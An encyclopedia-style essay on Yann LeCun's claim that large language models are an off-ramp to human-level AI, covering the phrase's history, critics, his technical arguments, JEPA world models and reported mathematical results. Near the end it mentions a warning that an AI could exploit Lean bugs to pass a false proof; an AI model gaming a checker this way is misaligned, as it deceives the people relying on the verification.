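# Yann LeCun's claim that large language models are an off-ramp on the road to human-level AI

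## What LeCun said and how the phrase spread

The off-ramp claim is the view that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, will not lead to machines with the full range of human mental abilities. The name comes from a Twitter post by Yann LeCun on 4 February 2023: "On the highway towards Human-Level AI, Large Language Model is an off ..." LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist when he wrote the post, left in November 2025, and now chairs AMI Labs, a startup building an alternative to large language models.

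A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns by "self-supervised prediction of upcoming text", as *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) puts it. "Self-supervised" means that nobody has to label the training material, because each guess can be checked against the word that actually comes next in the text. LeCun described the rest of the process on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Strictly, the network predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary. The system then draws one token, with likelier tokens drawn more often, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. "Autoregressive" means that each output becomes part of the next input in this way. LeCun told Fridman that LLMs "should be called autoregressive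 LLMs", and when he is being careful, he specifically rules out the autoregressive kind.

LeCun uses "human-level AI" for what most of the industry calls artificial general intelligence, or AGI, because he doesn't think human intelligence is general. In a Paris talk in February 2025, excerpted on the linguistics blog Language Log under the title *AMI not AGI?* (2025), he called human intelligence "actually quite specialized" and said that Meta preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI. Neither "human-level AI" nor AMI has a set threshold for when it has been achieved. LeCun usually lists four abilities that current systems lack or have only in primitive form: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. AGI is no better defined. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to popularise the term, concedes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that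 it has "no broadly accepted precise definition".

### Three readings of the metaphor

A driver who takes an off-ramp leaves the highway and stops heading for the original destination. The metaphor doesn't specify what is wrong with large language models as a route to human-level AI, and people have interpreted it in three ways.

The insufficiency reading is that scaling up LLMs alone, with more data and computing power, will not produce human-level AI. Someone can believe this and still expect the eventual system to be built around an LLM, with memory or planning added. The wrong-road reading is stronger. It is that human-level AI will come from a different design, in which LLMs play a minor part, if any. The diversion reading is that LLMs draw talent and funding away from research that would lead to human-level AI.

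The wrong-road reading implies that LLMs are insufficient for human-level AI, but insufficiency doesn't imply that they are the wrong road. The diversion reading also needs a premise about what would have happened otherwise. If LLMs fall short, but money from them funds the research that supplies the missing piece, or they help carry it out, then they are insufficient but not a diversion.

LeCun has asserted all three, at different times and with different emphasis. In early 2023 he mostly argued that LLMs were the wrong road. His LinkedIn post *My unwavering opinion on current (auto-regressive) LLMs* (2023), a list of fourteen points, predicted systems that would be factual and controllable, and added, "They just won't be auto-regressive LLMs." He wrote that human feedback could mitigate LLMs' tendency to make things up but could not fix it. In June 2023 he told a Meta press event in Paris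 that people who call such models unsafe are right, and added, "But it's also not the future", as quoted by the news site Futurism. A headline in Fortune (2023) turned this into a prediction that LLMs are "just a passing fad", which sounds harsher than the remark because LeCun was forecasting a replacement, and a technology can be very widely used until its replacement arrives.

The milder wording, that LLMs are insufficient, appears in his posts of about November 2023, which survive in a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Progress in AI, he wrote there, is "Not merely a question of more compute and more data." In March 2024 he told Fridman that as a path to human-level intelligence LLMs are "missing essential components". Fridman asked, in effect, whether an LLM could sit on top of a system that had learned how the physical world works, and handle tasks like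 booking a plane ticket. "Sure," LeCun answered. But later in the interview he described the design he expects to win, in which the language model has a much smaller role. The system works out its answer in an abstract form, then passes it to an autoregressive decoder, "which can be very simple", that puts it into words. He therefore keeps LLM-like parts in the design but doesn't think the intelligence will be in them.

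### From ladders to "complete BS"

Others had already used travel images to express the same doubt. In 2012 the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *The New Yorker* that deep learning was a better ladder, "but a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon." Marcus's *AI isn't over yet nor yet in the right place* (2023), a set of slides adapted from a talk of 23 December 2022, repeats the line and raises the question of what comes next if ever-taller ladders fail. The ladder fits the insufficiency reading because it points at the moon but is too short. LeCun's off-ramp, taken literally, is more damning because it leads somewhere else.

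The off-ramp line also came at an awkward time for LeCun. In November 2022 Meta withdrew Galactica, its own LLM for scientists, after three days of public criticism, and about two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT to enormous acclaim. LeCun defended Galactica, and a year later he was still blaming "a ravenous Twitter mob" for its withdrawal. His view of ChatGPT is in the title of Jacob Carpenter's *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'* (2023), published on 24 January. Four days later, LeCun (2023) posted that LLMs "are useful but they make stuff up". The off-ramp line followed within a week. His LinkedIn list applies the same limits to Galactica, which he had defended only as a writing aid for scientists, and this counts against the suspicion that he was criticizing LLMs out of sour grapes.

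LeCun gave the fullest version of the claim on 9 April 2024, at a Meta event in London. The Next Web's *Meta's AI chief* (2024) reported that he called LLMs "basically an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" for anyone seeking human-level intelligence. The quotation combines two readings of the phrase, with "distraction" suggesting a diversion and "dead end" the wrong road. He said such systems can never get there "unless you change the architecture". Some websites credit the "off-ramp" line to the Fridman podcast of the month before. This looks like a mistake, because in the podcast's long discussion of what LLMs lack, LeCun makes the same case without the road image.

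LeCun turned the claim into career advice at the VivaTech fair in Paris in May 2024. He told young developers to work on systems that lift the limitations of LLMs, because LLMs themselves were in the hands of large companies and "there's nothing you can bring to the table". The Decoder later quoted the short form, "don't work on LLMs". The reason he gave in Paris differs somewhat from the off-ramp argument, since a student could believe that LLMs lead all the way to human-level AI and still conclude that a university lab has no hope of competing. VentureBeat collected reactions from X. Some people agreed that the industry was fixated on LLMs. Others noted that Meta was building LLMs too and wondered whether LeCun wanted to reduce the competition, and one wrote that being told not to compete "makes me want to compete". LeCun replied that he was working on next-generation systems himself, so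 he was in effect inviting students to compete with him.

Since leaving Meta, LeCun has put more emphasis on the argument that LLMs divert effort from other approaches. In a *New York Times* interview of January 2026, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *An AI pioneer warns the tech 'herd' is marching into a dead end* (2026), he complained of a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley that leaves little room for alternatives. "The entire industry has been LLM-pilled," he said, using internet slang for uncritically adopting a belief. On 1 April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that hundreds of billions of dollars depended on the assumption that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence. "It's complete BS," he said, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

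By then LeCun had a financial interest in being right, since AMI Labs had just raised over $1 billion for the alternative. The diversion reading should be discounted somewhat when it comes from him, because investors who abandon LLMs could move their money to his company. But that interest doesn't explain his original claim, which he made in 2023 while his employer was spending heavily on LLMs, a conflict Futurism pointed out at the start of its report.

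He also told the *Times* that he had said all this "from the beginning", which is true at least as far back as early 2023. The interview quoted Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, who agreed that today's technology offers no path to true intelligence. But he noted that it is increasingly useful in lucrative work such as coding and that LeCun's newer methods are unproven. His position shows why the readings of LeCun's claim need separating, since he accepts that language models are insufficient but doesn't say what would work instead.

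### What the phrase does not claim

In The Next Web's report, LeCun says of LLMs, "They're useful, there's no question about that," just before the off-ramp line, but people who quote the line tend to leave that sentence out. He had made the same point in November 2023, when he wrote that one can find LLMs amazing and useful without thinking they are anywhere close to human-level intelligence. He still had to repeat it in about April 2026, when he posted, "I never said LLMs were not useful."

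That is accurate, but he has come to see LLMs as more useful. The 2023 list said that people should use current LLMs "as writing aids, not much more", and three years later he granted that they were useful with all the "bells and whistles" developers had added. The list made an exception for code, which has held up better. LeCun wrote that LLMs do well at code because the world a program manipulates is "limited, discrete, deterministic, and fully observable", and the real world is none of those things. Their success at programming therefore counts against his position less than the line about writing aids would suggest.

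LeCun still expects AI to advance. In London he said that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence, but not soon. At Brown he said that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced that they are on a good path. In the same posts of November 2023 he wrote that scaling autoregressive LLMs was giving diminishing returns and that a new architecture would make the next leap, but that deep learning, which uses neural networks, "will still be the foundation." The critic who accused him of borrowing disagrees with him on this last point.

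### Marcus, Goertzel and Chollet

Marcus and LeCun had been friends of a sort. They debated amicably at New York University in 2017 but fell out in January 2018, when Marcus published a critique of deep learning that LeCun dismissed as "mostly wrong". In early 2023 Marcus published a humorous piece, *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* (2023), made up almost entirely of things LeCun had posted that morning. The piece says that after ChatGPT "LeCun began to channel Marcus", and that the posts "may as well have been written by Marcus". The overlap he lists is real enough, and covers the weaknesses of LLMs, the hype, the limits of scaling and the need for machines to grasp intuitive physics. Marcus repeats the accusation in his slides, under a heading saying that his critics had "changed their tune".

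Marcus was clearly first in print, by more than ten years, with the general idea that a better technique may not reach the goal. But in 2012 he was criticizing deep learning as a whole, and LeCun has never accepted that broader criticism. LeCun rejects one way of using neural networks and proposes to replace it with another kind of neural network. Marcus can fairly say that LeCun came to agree with him on the narrow point that LLMs will not suffice, but they still disagree about what to build instead about as much as they did in 2018.

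According to a reader's comment under Marcus's piece, an anonymous Twitter user called Ubongo turned the phrase on LeCun, telling him, "You are on an offramp", and LeCun answered, "People have been telling me this during my entire career." The exchange is known here only at second hand, though the reply would be in character, since LeCun took up neural networks in the 1970s and 80s, when most researchers thought them hopeless. The commenter agreed with Ubongo, arguing that LeCun left the highway long ago by building his career on deep learning, which the commenter considers irrelevant to AGI.

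Other people repeated the line without the joke. Azeem Azhar, who writes about technology, shared LeCun's post on the day it appeared and called it an "important thread". By September 2023 the line had entered the research literature. Goertzel, citing the post by its web address, gives the wording as "On the road to AGI, Large Language Models are an off-ramp." This changes LeCun's "highway" to "road" and, more importantly, his "Human-Level AI" to "AGI", a term he avoids. Goertzel uses the line to mark the sceptical end of the debate, opposite the Microsoft researchers who had seen "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4. His own view lies between the two. He thinks improving LLMs step by step is not a workable route to human-level AI, but that LLMs could form significant parts of a system that gets there.

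The most forceful use of the phrase by someone other than LeCun came from François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google and the creator of ARC, a set of visual puzzles designed so that memorised knowledge would not help. In June 2024, a little over an hour into Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024), he called LLMs "more of an off-ramp on the path to AGI". He doesn't mention LeCun at that point, and his complaint is almost entirely that LLMs have drawn money and people away from other research. He says OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years, because it led the big laboratories to stop publishing their best research and started a wave of excitement that "sucked the oxygen out of the room", so that new money and people went only to LLMs. He says progress was faster in 2015 and 2016, when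 by his estimate a thousandth as many people worked on AI, because they were trying more directions.

Chollet argues the diversion reading better than LeCun did in his remark about a herd, because he explains how the diversion happens and what harm it does. His argument is weakest where it compares progress in 2015 and 2024, because he offers no measure of the rate in either year. His figure of five to ten years is a guess, which he introduces with "probably".

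Chollet is less critical of LLMs' design than LeCun is. He told Patel that LLMs supply the memory but not the intelligence, and that the way forward is to combine deep learning with a search through possible programs, using the neural network to guide the search. He also said he would change his mind if he saw models adapt on the fly to tasks unlike anything in their training data, whereas LeCun's one-line versions of the claim include no such condition. When Patel asked whether an LLM-type model that solved 80% of ARC would put the field on track for AGI, Chollet said "Quite possibly, yes", provided that nobody had trained it on material made to anticipate the test.

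### Cats, parrots and walls

Nobody appears to have counted how often people use the off-ramp phrase, and several similar phrases are better known. LeCun's own favourite is a comparison with cats. "Existing systems don't understand the world as well as a housecat," he said in a lecture at Columbia University on 18 October 2024, as reported by Grant Currin in *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (2024). He had made a similar joke in 2023, when someone proposed that talk of looming AGI should stop until there was a working house robot, and he added, "Or even just a working cat bot."

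In June 2026 the linguist Mark Liberman noted in *LLMs, cats, and fig trees* (2026) that the webcomic *Questionable Content* had taken up LeCun's comparison of LLMs with cats. One of Liberman's readers objected to LeCun that the important difference is in the training, since cats learn from the real world and LLMs from what people have written on the internet. This is also one of LeCun's own main arguments.

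The older phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from the title of a 2021 conference paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) cited it the same year. The phrase describes an LLM as stringing words together by probability without understanding what they mean. "Deep learning is hitting a wall" comes from the title of a 2022 essay by Marcus, and LeCun rejects it. When a Twitter user summed up a piece of news with those words in November 2023, LeCun corrected the summary and ended with "No wall." He also said that a pessimist could make a whole career of picking any difficult technology and complaining that "current approaches are hitting a wall and will never work". Readers may find this a little hypocritical given his own remarks about dead ends, though his defence would be that he proposes something else to build.

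Believers in LLMs had a slogan of their own, and they also turned the sceptics' slogans into jokes. According to Marcus's slides, "Scale is all you need" was in circulation by spring 2022, and making fun of sceptics had become a meme by that May. A good recent example is a headline by the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He posted it on 20 November 2026, the day the news broke that Anthropic's models had proved the most famous conjecture in number theory. The joke credits "stochastic parrots" with an achievement that the insult was supposed to rule out. Some readers missed the joke, and Aaronson soon had to add an update because people on social media were angrily asking how he dared to call LLMs stochastic parrots when they had just proved the Riemann Hypothesis.

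"Off-ramp" is harder to treat this way. A parrot that proves theorems is plainly absurd, but LeCun can accept that LLMs prove any number of theorems and still reply that the road doesn't lead to human-level AI. Ubongo's version avoided this problem by leaving out LLMs and putting LeCun on the ramp.

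## LeCun's argument against language models and for world models

LeCun proposed his alternative to large language models in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, published months before ChatGPT. It describes a machine that plans by predicting what its actions would do. He made most of his case against LLMs later, in posts and lectures. *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture he gave at Harvard on 28 March 2024, contains most of that case, under headings such as "Auto-Regressive Generative Models Suck!"

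LeCun argues that an LLM's errors accumulate as it writes, that it uses the same amount of computation for every token, that text carries too little information about the world, and that LLMs can't plan. The claim about errors is the most ambitious because, if it is true, making an autoregressive model bigger would only slightly delay its failure.

### Errors that accumulate

Suppose that each new token has a probability e of taking the model outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

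P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If one token in a hundred is bad (e = 1%), a 100-token answer is right about 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. Better training lowers e, but this only increases how long an answer can get before it probably goes wrong. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens when e is 1%, and about every 700 when it is 0.1%. For a million-token answer to have an even chance of being right, e would have to be below about 0.00007%. LeCun concludes on his slide that autoregressive LLMs "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

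The formula assumes that the model never repairs its errors and that they are independent, meaning a mistake at one token doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) points out that LeCun granted in his 2024 interview with Fridman that independence is a strong assumption. But the assumption that the model never repairs its errors matters much more.

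The best-known reply is a 2023 comment on *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. "LeCun is trivially wrong," the commenter wrote. "Proof: 'inner monologue works'." The commenter was very probably the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, since Gwern (2023) made the same objection about inner monologue on Twitter on 27 March. "Inner monologue" was an early name for chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A model can write a wrong result partway through, notice the mistake and correct it. The probability of error can therefore rise and then fall, whereas in LeCun's formula it can only rise.

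Suppose the model repairs a wrong state with probability c at each step. In the long run, moves from right to wrong must balance moves from wrong to right, so the share of correct states times e equals the share of wrong states times c. The share of correct states therefore settles at c/(c + e). With e = 0.01 as before and c = 0.2, it settles at about 95% and stays there even after a million tokens.

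LeCun's formula gives the chance that an answer contains no errors, while c/(c + e) gives the chance that the model is on the right track at a given moment. The second is closer to what matters for a proof or a program, where mistakes are acceptable if they are corrected along the way. But the model has to correct mistakes faster than it makes them. If c is only 0.001, the share of correct states falls to 9%.

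Some mistakes can't be repaired because the model never detects them or has already acted on them, for example by deleting a file. If one mistake in a hundred is like this, LeCun's formula applies with e = 0.0001, and the chance of success halves about every 7,000 tokens. His exponential is therefore right about irreparable errors, but the formula doesn't show how rare they are.

Miranda proposes plotting the success rates of real systems against the length of their output to see which model fits better. The systems would include a strict checker, such as the proof checker Lean, so that they could back up and try again after a bad step. If the model with repairs fits better, the lesson would be to add checkers to LLMs rather than abandon them. Miranda reports no results from this test.

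According to the marketing news site PPC Land, LeCun showed the formula again at a New York University seminar on 10 September 2025, with "assuming independence of errors" added and "not fixable" still in place. He now states that assumption but not the more important one, that a model cannot repair its earlier errors.

### Drifting away from the training data

A better version of the argument doesn't need the formula. The LessWrong post quotes it from a user called Razied, who at first agreed with LeCun. An LLM learns to continue text that people wrote, but as it generates a long answer, it is increasingly continuing its own text. Razied's example was chess commentary by ChatGPT, in which the model writes that the queen is gone when it is still on the board. Chess books don't contain such mistakes, so the model has seen little text that shows how to continue after one. It treats its error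 as fact, and the rest of the game stops making sense.

Razied also put this mathematically. Let τ be the average amount, per token, by which the LLM's output is less probable than typical human writing (measured in logarithms, by the standards of human writing). Over n tokens the gap becomes a factor of exp(−nτ), so even a tiny difference per token eventually becomes enormous. The post's author replied that almost any two processes eventually drift apart in this sense. An LLM doesn't have to reproduce the statistics of human writing to make sense, any more than one person has to be a clone of another. It also isn't certain that τ is positive, though Razied thought it was, because an LLM that always picks the most likely word can produce text that is duller but more probable than human writing.

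Razied tried the chess example again with GPT-4, which played decent, legal moves until about 30 moves into the game, then lost track of the board. By the end of the discussion, Razied was "less and less convinced" that LLMs were doomed.

Even so, I think most of the drift argument survives as a criticism of training by pure imitation. -- 

Razied also located the problem there, writing that it was "not coming from the autoregressive part". A model that had seen many examples of its own mistakes, each followed by a correction, would stay coherent for much longer, but Razied doubted that anyone could assemble enough examples. Developers have since found an easier way to get them. They have models attempt problems with checkable answers, then train them on the successful attempts, including any mistakes made along the way.

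### The same computation for every token

LeCun also writes in his slides that LLMs have "a constant number of computational steps between input and output". This is true of each token. A network with 100 layers runs through all 100 once per token, so if the model has to answer yes or no straight away, it has the same 100 steps to decide whether 7 is prime as to decide whether a 300-digit number is.

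Chain of thought lets a language model use more computation on an answer by writing more tokens, though the computation per token stays fixed. If a model with 100 layers writes 10,000 tokens of working before it answers, it runs through its layers 10,000 times, which makes a million steps, and each pass can use what earlier passes wrote down.

The limit does matter when a model can't write out its reasoning. In a 2026 paper listed in Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, Woodruff and colleagues estimate that, without chain of thought, frontier models have an even chance of solving problems about three minutes long.

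LeCun answered, speaking to Fridman, that the computation then depends on how many tokens the model produces, when it should depend on how hard the question is. People think longer about harder questions, and do much of that thinking before they choose any words. This is one reason he wants a system to work out its answer in abstract form first. The other is that he considers it wasteful to generate many strings of tokens and keep the best.

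He may well be right about the waste, but this is a weaker claim than the one on the slide, since an inefficient method can still reach the right answer, and models trained to reason at length tend to write more on harder problems. The same slides list "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things LLMs are not good for. The claim about math no longer holds now that Anthropic's models have proved the Riemann hypothesis.

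### Text as thin data

LeCun's third claim is that an LLM gets much less data from text than a young child gets through sight. In his 2024 slides, he considers an LLM trained on 10¹³ tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through. He compares it with a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours and has 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second. By these figures, the child has received about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much as the LLM, and passed the LLM's total after 300 waking hours, or about a month.

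By the September 2025 seminar, most of that lead had gone:

| LeCun's estimate | March 2024 | September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text used to train an LLM | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| What a four-year-old has seen | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child's data divided by LLM's | about 55 | about 1.2 |

The text figure rose because LLMs now train on more text. The child's figure fell tenfold, as it would if each nerve fibre carried 1 byte a second instead of 10. On the newer figures, a child needs more than three years to take in more data than an LLM. LeCun's slide still said a four-year-old "has seen more data than an LLM", which is true, but by a margin much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

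A more basic objection is that raw bytes aren't the same as useful information, since what a child sees at one moment is nearly identical to what it saw a moment before. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, a LessWrong post, checks LeCun's calculation and finds that the real information content is probably far lower. Chollet has put the visual system's actual input at under 1 megabyte a second, while LeCun's 2024 figures imply 20 megabytes. People who are blind from birth also grow up with ordinary intelligence, though touch and hearing supply some of what they miss.

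A fair defence of LeCun is that a system learning by prediction needs repetition in its data, because a signal without patterns can't be predicted. Some knowledge also hardly appears in text, since few people write down how a cup feels as it starts to slip. This argument is about the kind of data, so it would hold even if the byte counts favoured text. LeCun's better evidence for it is that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice.

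### Planning by imagining actions

LeCun's last complaint is that LLMs don't plan by working out what their actions would lead to. His own design plans in a loop. A perception module turns what the machine senses into an abstract description of the current state of the world. A world model predicts the next state from that description and an imagined action. By running it repeatedly, the machine can predict the result of a series of actions. A cost module scores the predicted states by how far they are from the goal, with extra "guardrail" costs for outcomes the designers want to rule out. The machine then searches for the series of actions with the lowest total cost. Engineers have long used this method, called model predictive control. LeCun's addition is that the machine should learn the world model by observation.

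For long tasks, LeCun wants several of these loops stacked. His example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. At the top level, the system plans to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport then becomes the goal for the level below, where the system plans to go down to the street and find a taxi, and so on down to muscle movements.

An LLM can do something similar in words. It can propose an action, write down what it expects to happen, act, and revise the plan if the result is different. So the dispute is mostly about how accurate its predictions are, especially about the physical world. Jiang's Chinese article on world models, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026), describes a 2024 study in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour,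 which suggests that it had learned the directions without learning the city's street map.

In the same article, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, expresses doubt about LeCun's position. She says that "world model" has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody knows exactly what such a model should represent or whether having one would produce general intelligence.

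### JEPA and the problem of collapse

LeCun thinks that training a network to predict the next frames of a video, much as an LLM predicts the next token, fails to produce a world model because most of what is in a video is unpredictable. An LLM can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but no network can list every way the leaves on a tree might move. A network that has to predict each pixel uses its capacity on unpredictable details such as the leaves.

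LeCun proposes the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns the past and present into a representation, a list of numbers describing the scene. During training, it does the same for the future. A predictor network then predicts the future's representation from the present's, given the action taken. The encoder can leave out details that are hard to predict, such as the movement of leaves, and keep the path of a thrown ball. The predictor also takes a latent variable, which represents what can't be determined from the present, such as which way a car will turn.

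The freedom to leave things out creates a problem. The encoder can leave out everything and give the same list of numbers for every scene. The prediction is then always perfect and the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. LeCun's slides counter it with four terms in the training objective:

- maximise the information in the representation of the present;
- maximise the information in the representation of the future;
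- minimise the prediction error;
- minimise the information in the latent variable.

The first two terms stop the encoder from discarding all the information in its input. Without the last term, the latent variable could contain the future, and the predictor could copy it without learning anything about how the world works.

Researchers have used several other remedies. One generates the targets with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, though LeCun admits in his slides that "we don't completely understand why it works!" about this family of methods. *LeWAM* (2026), a more recent JEPA for controlling robots, instead forces the representations to spread out evenly in all directions.

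### Results with robots

Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the best-documented attempt to run the whole loop on a robot. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, first trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each video and trained the system to predict the representation of the missing parts, using the slowly updated copy of the encoder to prevent collapse. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm video and records of the arm's movements. Nobody labelled the clips with the task or whether the robot had succeeded.

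To direct the arm, the researchers gave the system a photograph of the goal. The system sampled many series of movements, predicted where each would lead, and compared the predicted representation with that of the photograph. It repeated this several times, each time sampling around the best series from the previous round. It then made the first movement of the best series, observed the result and planned again. In two labs absent from the training data, the arm came within 4 cm of its target in each of three reaching tests. It also picked up and placed objects, but for these tasks the researchers supplied photographs of two intermediate stages and fixed in advance how many steps to spend on each. People therefore did the part of the planning that the upper levels of LeCun's design are meant to do.

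It was also slow. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that it took about 16 seconds to plan each action, though a comparable system that generated video took about 4 minutes.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), which Meta researchers released in October 2026, is a much larger version. The researchers trained predictors of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, and tested them in over 50,000 episodes on real and simulated arms. The arm now works from a single photograph of the final state, including when it picks up and places objects. As training compute grows, prediction error falls smoothly and task success rises. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10²² arithmetic operations could solve the tasks that involved handling objects. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper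 by accident and dropped the object.

These results support LeCun's claim that a machine can learn a usable world model mostly by watching. They give less support to his argument about errors. Both systems predict several steps ahead by feeding each prediction back in as input, so they are autoregressive too, and their errors can accumulate in the same way. Zholus and colleagues train the model on its own predictions to make it "robust to its own errors", and V-JEPA 2 gets a new view of the real scene after every movement. Both therefore rely on repairing errors, as Gwern said LLMs do. RoboJEPA's main finding, that bigger models with more compute do better, also resembles the argument scaling proponents make.

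### AMI Labs

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, announced a $1.03 billion seed round on 9 March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). This was reportedly the largest seed round ever for a European startup. Alexandre LeBrun, who co-founded the health-AI company Nabla, runs AMI Labs from Paris. In early June, the company had about a dozen staff and no product.

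In September Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice president of world models and a senior author of V-JEPA 2, told a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report of the event, adds that AMI has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. None of this is damning for a company less than a year old whose research is expected to take years. But the robot results that best support its approach came from Meta, LeCun's former employer.

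## How scaling proponents answered and what models have done since

Scaling proponents expect larger models and more training of the present kind to reach human-level AI or come close. They argue that a model has to understand what a text is about to predict the next word well enough. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known illustration in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. At the end of a detective novel, the detective announces who did it, and the next word is a name. A model that only knew which words tend to follow which would have to pick a suspect more or less at random, so a model that gets the name right in novels it has never seen must have kept track of the clues.

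Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, put this case to LeCun in a public debate around the time LeCun left Meta. The Decoder reports that Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, where the simple rule of leaving more offspring produced enormous complexity. He pointed out that LLMs had solved Math Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers had found unprogrammed pathways for doing mathematics inside the networks. He saw no sign that the gains from more data and computing power were running out.

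LeCun answered that the method doesn't carry over to the real world, where no model can list the possible futures as it can list tokens. He also repeated his complaint that LLMs need far more text than anyone could read. Brown's analogy does little to answer that complaint. Evolution shows that a crude objective can produce intelligence, but it took billions of years to do so.

### Pushed tables and jammed gears

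Scaling proponents also often point to LeCun's past predictions. In January 2022, on an earlier episode of Fridman's podcast, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but he believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. A little over a year later, GPT-4 could answer such questions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the remark in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) as an example of sceptics being quickly proved wrong, and "GPT-5000" became a standard taunt.

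LeCun wrongly assumed that a model can learn a fact from text only if the fact is written down somewhere. Many stories mention drinks that spill when someone bumps a table, and a model can infer the rule from those. This example illustrates the scaling proponents' positive case. LeCun can still argue that describing what happens to a cup is different from predicting its motion well enough to catch it, and he has since shifted most of his argument to that distinction.

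The second meme came from a puzzle he posed in 2023. If seven gears are arranged in a ring, each meshed with its two neighbours, and someone turns one clockwise, which way does another turn? None can turn, because neighbouring gears must turn in opposite directions and seven is an odd number. Users reported that GPT-4 got this right once they told it that the question came from Yann LeCun and that he doubted the power of AIs like it.

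It's a good joke but weak evidence. Trying different prompts until one works shows that the model can sometimes solve the puzzle, but not how often. Once a puzzle is famous, later models may also have been trained on the answer. But LeCun had offered the puzzle to show what LLMs couldn't do, and a single failure is equally weak evidence of that.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provides much better evidence, because the problems are new and a computer can check the answers. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows its expected pattern. On 12 August 2026, Howlett reported in *Scientific American* (*No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*) that Anthropic's Claude had made progress on a related problem but couldn't prove the hypothesis. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic,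 released a proof he had found with Claude.

Almost nobody had expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. Metaculus, a forecasting site, predicted 2035 just before the announcement and had predicted the 2040s as recently as July, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated about 2050, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Williams also traces the six months before the proof. In May, OpenAI announced that an LLM had resolved a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of results at once.

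Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the code the same day, using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to run the checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend on only three standard axioms.

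The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had confirmed:

- the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis;
- the code compiles, as dozens of people had found;
- the theorem it proves is that statement, according to two independent comparison tools;
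- several separately written proof checkers accept the proof.

The last point matters because Aaronson had warned the day before that bugs in Lean have let through proofs that 0 = 1, and that an AI with enough motivation could exploit such a bug. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

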